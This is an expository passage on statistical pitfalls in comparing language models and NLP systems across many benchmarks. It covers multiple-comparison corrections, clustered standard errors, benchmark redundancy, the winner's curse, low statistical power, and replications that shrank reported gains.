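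The word similarity counts need a correction in the other direction. GloVe scored higher on YP-130, so that dataset can't count as a win for word2vec. Removing it lowers the naive count at the 0.05 level from 8 to 7 and the Bonferroni count from 6 to 5. Also removing WS-353, whose word pairs are already in its two subsets, lowers them to 6 and 4. Some of the p-values are also hard to believe. On MC-30, which has only 30 word pairs, a lead of 0.045 has a p-value of 0.0001, while on WS-353-REL a lead of 0.111 has a p-value of 0.21.

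The Bonferroni correction limits the risk of counting false wins, but it doesn't ensure that each true win adds new evidence. If word2vec is truly better on WS-353-SIM and on WS-353, counting two wins is correct, even though the second may add almost nothing to the first. A researcher could raise the count further by splitting a dataset into overlapping parts, and every claimed win could still be true.

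### Many models on one benchmark

Tests also overlap when researchers compare several models on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports a simulation of four equally good models, in which the six pairwise tests produced at least one false win in 19.2% of runs. For six independent tests, the rate would be 26.5%. The simulated rate is lower because a model that happens to score high tends to beat the other three in the same run, so the false wins fall in fewer runs. The expected rate for four independent, normally distributed averages is about 20%. The Bonferroni correction reduced the simulated rate to 4.2%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all four models at once, had a rate of 5.2%.

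Juan Francisco Mandujano Reyes, who ran the simulation, also compared six real models with about seven billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The models answered the same 1,497 questions, and their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, and three still did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

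One of those three is borderline. Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat Yi-6B by 3.8 points with a p-value of about 0.003, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. A mixed-effects model, which explicitly represents differences between subjects and between questions, gives a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold.

This analysis compares many models on one benchmark, so the 15 tests are between models, not datasets. The benchmark's 14 subjects only group the questions. The results therefore can't show how many datasets a model is better on, but they show that correction matters even on a single benchmark.

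### Standard errors for groups of questions

When researchers know which items belong together, they can allow for it in the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. A cluster might be all the questions about one passage, or all the translations of one maths problem. The standard error of a model's average score is:

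SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The triple sum adds the products of the deviations from s̄ for every two different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

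To compare two models, Miller applies the same idea to the differences between their scores. Let D_c be the sum, over all the questions in cluster c, of each difference minus the average difference. The formula then reduces to:

SE_clustered = √(Σ_c D_c²) / n

Suppose two models each answer eight maths problems in three languages, which gives 24 answers per model. The new model solves two problems in every language, the old model misses those two in every language, and the models get the same results on the other six. The new model's lead is 6/24, or 25 percentage points.

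- Treating the 24 answers as independent gives a standard error of 9.0 points and a 95% interval from 7 to 43 points, a clearly significant lead.
- For clusters, D_c is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 for the two problems that differ and −0.75 for the other six. The squares add up to 13.5, so the standard error is √13.5 / 24, or 15.3 points. The interval runs from −5 to 55 points, and the lead is no longer significant.

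Even the second interval is too narrow, because the normal approximation behind it needs many clusters. The models differ on only two problems, and a sign test on them gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* similarly finds that formulas based on the central limit theorem usually underestimate uncertainty dramatically on small benchmarks, and advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

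Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

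We can use the MGSM ratio to estimate how much evidence the translations add. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, 2,500 translated questions are equivalent to about 2,500 / 1.88², or roughly 700, independent ones. The ten languages therefore provide about as much information about the model's average score as 2.8 independent test sets of 250 problems.

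If the errors on N datasets all have correlation r with one another, their average is as precise as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent datasets. For MGSM, r is about 0.28, so the equivalent number of independent datasets could not exceed 1/r, or about 3.5, however many languages the researchers added.

These figures describe one model's score. When two models answer the same questions, some of the shared difficulty cancels out, so clustering may matter less for the difference between their scores, but it can still change a conclusion. In Miller's invented example, a model called Dreadnought leads another, Galleon, by 2.7 points on MGSM. The clustered standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the lead isn't significant. Ignoring the clusters while keeping the same correlation between the models' scores would have reduced the standard error to about 1.0 and made the lead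 seem significant.

### How many separate things benchmarks measure

Recent studies have measured how similarly benchmarks rank language models. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. If the first component explains nearly all the variation, the benchmarks rank the models in almost the same order.

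Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, convert these components into an effective number of benchmarks:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation that one component explains. The result is 1 if a single component explains all the variation and N if N components explain equal amounts. The Open LLM Leaderboard gives six scores to each of 4,576 models, but the effective number is only 1.7. Two of the six, MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), have a correlation of 0.96.

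MMLU-Pro is even more redundant. Its 14 subjects range from physics to the humanities, but the average correlation between their scores is 0.95, and the effective number of subjects is 1.1. These figures are consistent, because if all N scores have correlation r, the formula becomes N / (1 + (N − 1)r²), which gives 1.1 for 14 subjects at 0.95. Beating another model on all 14 subjects is therefore evidence of little more than one general advantage.

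Other studies also find fewer components than benchmarks, though the number varies. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explains 95% of the variation across 23 cybersecurity tasks, but the study covers only ten models. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), two components explain 90% of the variation in the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, across 5,452 models. Explaining the same share takes six components for 56 text-embedding tasks and eight for 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

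*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. An earlier study that it cites found 66% across 591 models. Some benchmarks are barely correlated, such as the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (0.04), although the paper accepts correlations based on as few as five models. In *Messier* (2026), which covers AI-agent tasks such as programming and operating software, the first component explains 55% of the variation across 55 models, and three components are needed to explain 80%.

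Using these effective numbers to correct p-values, for instance by dividing 0.05 by 1.7 instead of by 6, would be wrong. They describe how scores vary across a population of models, where large models beat small ones on almost everything, mostly because they are more capable. When only two models are compared, the errors can still be independent across benchmarks that have separate questions. Sha and Zhao treat the effective number as a way to screen for redundancy, not as a literal count.

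The effective number also depends on which models are included. The correlation between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and examined 500 at a time, the effective number was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 for fairly strong ones and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. The gap between two of the strongest models may therefore vary across benchmarks more than one would expect from the full leaderboard.

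Several wins on benchmarks that nearly always agree show little more breadth than a single win. A win on a benchmark that often disagrees with the rest adds more. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective number by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changes it by 0.30.

Redundant datasets also distort averages by giving one ability extra weight. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the top model on the leaderboard fell to fourth. Similarly, the averages at CoNLL 2017 and 2018 counted a language several times if it had several treebanks.

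### First in 15 languages, but not for human judges

At WMT25, the automatic ranking placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged, all except English to Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, it had the highest score among the machine systems only for English to Korean, and its median place among them was fourth. Readers who had treated the 15 automatic results as independent evidence of translation quality could hardly have doubted that it was the best system.

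| Language pair | Automatic place | Human place among machine systems | Human score | Best machine system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 7 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 13 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the difference. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on two automatic measures, XCOMET and GEMBA. The automatic ranking used other versions of the same two measures, so the system had been trained to do well on something very close to the test.

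*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that some systems were optimized for its measures, and it averaged five scores to reduce the problem. It also noted that learned measures often correlate highly with one another, so the five scores gave less protection than five independent scores would have.

Training on these measures can't directly explain every result. For Maasai and Bhojpuri, the organizers used only chrF++, which compares the characters in a translation with those in a human reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first for Maasai. In Egyptian Arabic, nine of the 18 machine systems received human scores below 4, so the judges probably penalized a fault that the automatic measures don't detect, such as using the wrong variety of Arabic.

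Consistent results across language pairs can be misleading. In the automatic ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 of the 16 language pairs (two-sided sign test, p = 0.0005), but in the human scores, Gemini was better on 14 of the 16 (p = 0.004). Both p-values are too small because 13 of the pairs share English texts, but the shared texts can't explain why the two measures give opposite results.

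The Holm procedure would not have solved the problem either, because Shy-hunyuan-MT's high automatic scores were probably not due to chance. Testing more languages with the same measures would have repeated the bias and made the system's lead look more certain. Human judgements revealed the problem because they did not have the same weaknesses as the automatic measures.

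## What many comparisons do to the size of reported gains

People who want to use a new method need to know how much better it is, as well as whether it is better. Selecting results by their statistical significance tends to exaggerate the gains, even when every one of them is real, and the exaggeration is worst on small test sets.

### When half a point looks like more than one

Suppose a new tagger is truly 0.5 points more accurate than an old one on each of 20 independent datasets. The observed gains are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5.

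In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a gain is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors, or 0.82 points. The new tagger therefore needs at least 0.32 points of good luck to get a significant win. It has that much luck 26% of the time, so about five of the 20 datasets produce one. If δ is the true gain and SE the standard error, the average observed gain on those datasets is:

average significant gain = δ + SE × φ(c) / P(Z > c), where c = 1.645 − δ/SE

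Here φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and P(Z > c) is the power. In the example, c is 0.645 and the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.324 / 0.259, or about 1.12 points. A paper that highlighted the five significant datasets would report more than twice the true gain even though all five wins are real, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

The table repeats the calculation for other true gains.

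| True gain on every dataset | Chance of significance on each | Expected significant datasets out of 20 | Average observed gain on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.2 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 64% | 12.8 | 1.29 |
| 1.5 | 91% | 18.2 | 1.59 |

The last column is nearly the same whether the true gain is zero or half a point. A reader who sees a significant gain of 1.1 points therefore can't tell from its size whether the tagger is better. The number of datasets with a significant gain is a much better guide, but only if the authors report all 20.

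A Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration worse. The observed gain on a dataset has to reach 1.40 points to pass, which happens 3.5% of the time. On average, 0.7 datasets pass per experiment, and in about half of experiments none do. The gains that pass average 1.60 points, more than three times the true gain.

Averaging all 20 results avoids both problems. The average has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 = 0.11, so a gain of 0.5 is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The average isn't exaggerated, because nobody selected the results that went into it.

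With very low power, a significant result can even have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by Gelman and Carlin in which a study has 6% power. Its significant results exaggerate the true effect almost tenfold on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign.

### How small a gain can a test set detect?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) measured this problem in NLP in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that a significance test would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. The table shows both gains, in percentage points, for seven test sets from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks.

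| Test set | Examples | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below the detectable gain. If the true gain on MRPC were 0.63 points, a test would detect it only about one time in five. Because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, Card and colleagues had to estimate the results, and they predicted that about 51% of the claimed improvements would have been significant and that only 46% had adequate power.

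They also give an example in which a new model is truly two points better than the old one and the two agree on 90% of the questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and the significant gains average nearly four points. With 2,000 questions, the power is close to 80%, and the significant gains exaggerate the true gain by about 10% on average.

Card and colleagues estimated that a translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a gain of one BLEU point, based on systems for a single language pair. Evaluations using human ratings often had less power. The most common design at a leading 2019 conference used 100 items with three raters each. With typical variation in ratings, this design reliably detects only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

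These estimates treat each task separately, and Card and colleagues left the power of a claim across several tasks for later work. That power can be very different from the power on a single task. In the example with 20 datasets, power is 26% on each dataset but 99.8% for the average.

More recent evaluations of AI agents often use very small test sets because each task is expensive to run. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) derives the smallest gap in success rate that can be significant. As in the sign test, two agents can differ significantly only if at least six tasks are solved by one agent and not the other, even if the same agent solves all six. With n tasks, the gap must therefore be at least 6/n.

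- For 48 tasks from SWE-bench, which tests software repair, the minimum is 12.5 points. Real agents each succeed on some tasks where the other fails, so 80% power requires a true gap of 20.7 points.
- For 33 tasks from AssistantBench, the minimum is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents are only 15.2 points apart. No pair can differ significantly, even without a correction.
- For 65 tasks from SciCode, the minimum of 9.2 points equals the whole range of scores, and no comparison survives the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

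Correcting for 20 comparisons with Bonferroni would raise the minimum from six tasks to ten, or 20.8 points on the SWE-bench tasks.

Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge have a similar problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) recovered 53 published comparisons of win rates and found that 70% of the claimed improvements were smaller than the benchmark could detect. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median claimed improvement of about 7 points.

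Larger test sets don't remove the variation between training runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, a comparison with 80% power to detect a gain of Δ needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² runs of each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about five points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a two-point gain takes 99.

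### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

If selection exaggerates gains, they should shrink when other researchers measure them again. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tried to remeasure the gains of nine English taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported as the most accurate of its time. Six still ran. Researchers had compared the taggers on one fixed division of Wall Street Journal articles into training and test data, and on that division every tagger was significantly better than its predecessor.

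Gorman and Bedrick then divided the sentences at random 20 times, retrained the taggers each time, and applied a Bonferroni correction for the 20 trials. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new annotations.

| Comparison | Gain on the fixed division (points) | Significant random divisions out of 20 | Same for OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | +0.68 | 20 | 20 |
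| LAPOS over Collins | +0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | +0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | +0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | +0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Four of the five gains held up on the original annotations. The one that failed was larger on the fixed division than two that held up, so the size of a small gain on one test set was a poor guide to whether it was real. On OntoNotes, Stanford was less accurate than LAPOS in 14 of the 20 trials.

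NLP4J's published accuracy was 0.32 points higher than Stanford's, but Gorman and Bedrick measured a difference of only 0.07 points. Flair's lead over NLP4J grew from 0.21 points in the published results to 0.32 in theirs.

The 20 divisions reuse the same sentences, all from one newspaper, so they are not independent confirmations. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random divisions also make performance look too good. Even divisions designed to be as difficult as possible often underestimate the errors on new text. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later proposed a Bayesian comparison of taggers that combines results from several datasets.

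Gains in mathematical reasoning held up less well. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published models on six benchmarks under the same conditions. AIME 2024, one of the three small benchmarks, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and an unchanged model's score had a standard deviation of about five points between runs. The researchers therefore averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the others.

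The table shows each model's gain, in percentage points, over the model it was trained from. The first three were trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker was trained on a larger model's worked solutions.

| Benchmark | Open-RS1 | FastCuRL | DeepScaleR | OpenThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.2 | +7.6 | +8.3 | +18.2 |
| AIME 2025 | −1.0 | +4.7 | +8.0 | +18.7 |
| AMC 2023 | +3.5 | +7.3 | +4.7 | +18.6 |
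| MATH500 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +2.9 | +11.2 |
| Minerva | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.8 | +4.1 | +3.1 | +16.9 |
| Average | +0.6 | +4.5 | +4.6 | +14.4 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They conclude that most reinforcement learning on this starting model brought little improvement, and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. Models trained on worked solutions showed large and consistent gains.

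However, the results don't support such a sharp distinction between DeepScaleR and FastCuRL. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe FastCuRL's gains as modest because the one on AIME 2025 was not significant, but FastCuRL outscores its starting model on all six benchmarks, with almost the same average gain as DeepScaleR. Judging each benchmark separately hides this. The two models share one set of baseline scores, so if those scores were low by chance, both models' gains would have been inflated.

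Re-tests of model designs also found few improvements. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested published changes to the transformer, the standard design of language models. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same data and settings, and averaged its accuracy over 12 tasks. They count 20 changes, but one of these is the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, six were nominally better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it.

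Only two of the six improvements, Softpick (+0.9 points) and HybridNorm (+0.7), survived a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. When the researchers trained larger models with three billion parameters, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts.

Even these two results are less certain than their p-values suggest. Zhao and colleagues estimated the variation between training runs from three runs of the baseline, then treated the estimate as exact. They also trained Softpick three times, and a test that allows for uncertainty in the estimate gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, this is 0.10, so Softpick's result would not remain significant after the correction either, although the three largest losses, of 6 to 16 points, would.

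None of these re-tests used a random sample of published gains. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, selected changes that covered the main types of design. The re-tests show that reported gains can shrink or vanish, but they don't show what share of all gains in NLP would do so.

### Nine models on one benchmark

Correction can also change a ranking on a single large benchmark. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published accuracies of nine language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After the Holm procedure was applied to all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant.

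| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |

The other 33 pairs all differ significantly, so most of the ranking is secure. Holm's correction had already found those 33 significant when it reached the three pairs in the table, so it multiplied the smallest p-value among the three by only three. Without correction, an ordinary test on the published accuracies gives p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029 for these three differences.

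The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers for each model from its average and compared the lists as if the models had answered different questions. A paired test would account for the fact that some questions are harder for every model. If two models' results on the same question had a correlation of only 0.2, all three gaps would probably be significant. Three out of eight is therefore an upper limit on the number of gaps that are not significant, as Chandrahas notes, and the true number could be zero.

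Like the MMLU-Pro analysis, this example compares many models on one benchmark. Correction has the same effect across many datasets, since the gaps that lose significance are mostly small ones whose p-values were just below 0.05.

### Selection before publication

Researchers can also select results before anyone sees them. A correction then can't work properly, because readers don't know how many results there were.

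Suppose a new tagger and an old one are equally good on 20 datasets, the measured difference on each again has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the authors report only the ten datasets with the best results for the new tagger. Its average gain on those ten will be about 0.38 points. A reader who thinks they were the whole experiment will calculate a standard error of 0.16 for the average and conclude that the gain is significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.008.

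The choice of tasks can decide which model wins even if nobody intends to cheat. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on every selection of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so small differences could easily change their order. Most models did not win on any selection, but an author whose model was among the six winners could have found a selection on which it came first.

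Authors can also choose how to score the output. Marie and colleagues processed the same Japanese-to-English translations from one system in several common ways and got BLEU scores ranging from 25.5 to 27.8. Authors who compare their score with one copied from another paper can therefore report a two-point gain that comes only from differences in processing.

Reporting the best of several training runs causes a bias that more datasets don't remove. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers train the old method once and the new one five times on each dataset, and report the new method's best score. The new method's expected lead is 0.58 points on every dataset. Its average lead over 20 datasets has a standard error of 0.13 and looks about as convincing as the real half-point gain in the first example.

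*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be when testing methods that train a model on its own answers. With a method that selects answers by majority vote, accuracy rose by 4.0 points in the first run but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the next two. With another method, STaR, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three runs.

Reports on new models rarely contain enough information to check for this. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) used language models to classify the contents of 40 randomly sampled reports. Only four stated more than one training run. The reports made 73 claims about new designs or training methods, and 19 of these came with a comparison that changed nothing else. Training a large model twice is expensive, so in many cases there was probably only one run. A single run rules out picking the best of several, but it doesn't show how much of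 the result is due to luck.

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard.

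The same model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The difference was well within the margin of error of about 20 points for each score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

With a margin of error of 20 points, the standard error is roughly 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score just over 20 points too high on average, by luck. Picking the best version would raise the score more if the versions really differed. Singh and colleagues also simulated this benefit. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, and these figures can't both be right.

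Testing several versions and releasing the best is a normal part of development, and the chosen version may really be better. The bias arises when a developer uses the same votes or test questions both to choose a version and to report its score. Measuring the chosen version again on new data removes the bias. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) did this in reinforcement learning, for programs that a search had selected as the best of many candidates. On seven of nine tasks, the new score was lower than the one used to select the program, and the paper reports the new scores.

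Measuring how often NLP researchers drop datasets or training runs is much harder. If they tended to publish only favourable results, small studies should report larger gains than big ones, because a small study reaches significance only when its measured gain is large. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in 117 comparisons based on human ratings. The correlation was weak (−0.07) and not significant, so the check neither revealed nor ruled out selective publication.

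### Why many reported gains are still real

Large gains survive even a strict correction because the required gain grows slowly with the number of tests. With one-sided tests, it is 1.6 standard errors for one test, 2.8 for 20, 3.3 for 100 and 4.1 for the 2,850 in the WMT example. A gain of five standard errors passes all of these thresholds, and the winner's curse inflates it negligibly because it would have passed without luck.

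Small gains can be real too, and they add up. In Gorman and Bedrick's replication, three of the five steps from TnT to Flair were smaller than 0.15 points, but together the five raised accuracy from 96.46% to 97.74%, removing more than a third of the errors.

A significant result from a low-powered test isn't necessarily false, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* calls it a misconception that such results are very likely to be flukes. In the example with a true gain of half a point everywhere, each test has only 26% power, yet all the wins are genuine and only their sizes are wrong. Across a field, however, low power raises the share of false wins if many new methods bring no improvement. In the earlier example where one new method in ten is a real improvement, lowering the power from 80% to 26% raises the share of false wins from 36% to 63%.

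Repeated wins on separate datasets are evidence of a gain even when few of them are statistically significant. The tagger with the half-point gain would lead on about 17 of the 20 datasets. If it were no better than the old one, it would lead on 17 or more in only about one in 800 experiments. This argument holds only if the authors report every dataset and the datasets don't share the same errors.

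The strongest objection to strict correction is that it hides gains like this one. With a Bonferroni correction, half of such experiments show no improvement, although the tagger is better on all 20 datasets. A researcher who wants to know whether the method helps in general should therefore combine the results instead of testing them one by one. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how prompt wording affects language models used as judges, bases its main claims on pooled results because, on one of its tasks, 13 of 20 separate results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they showed.
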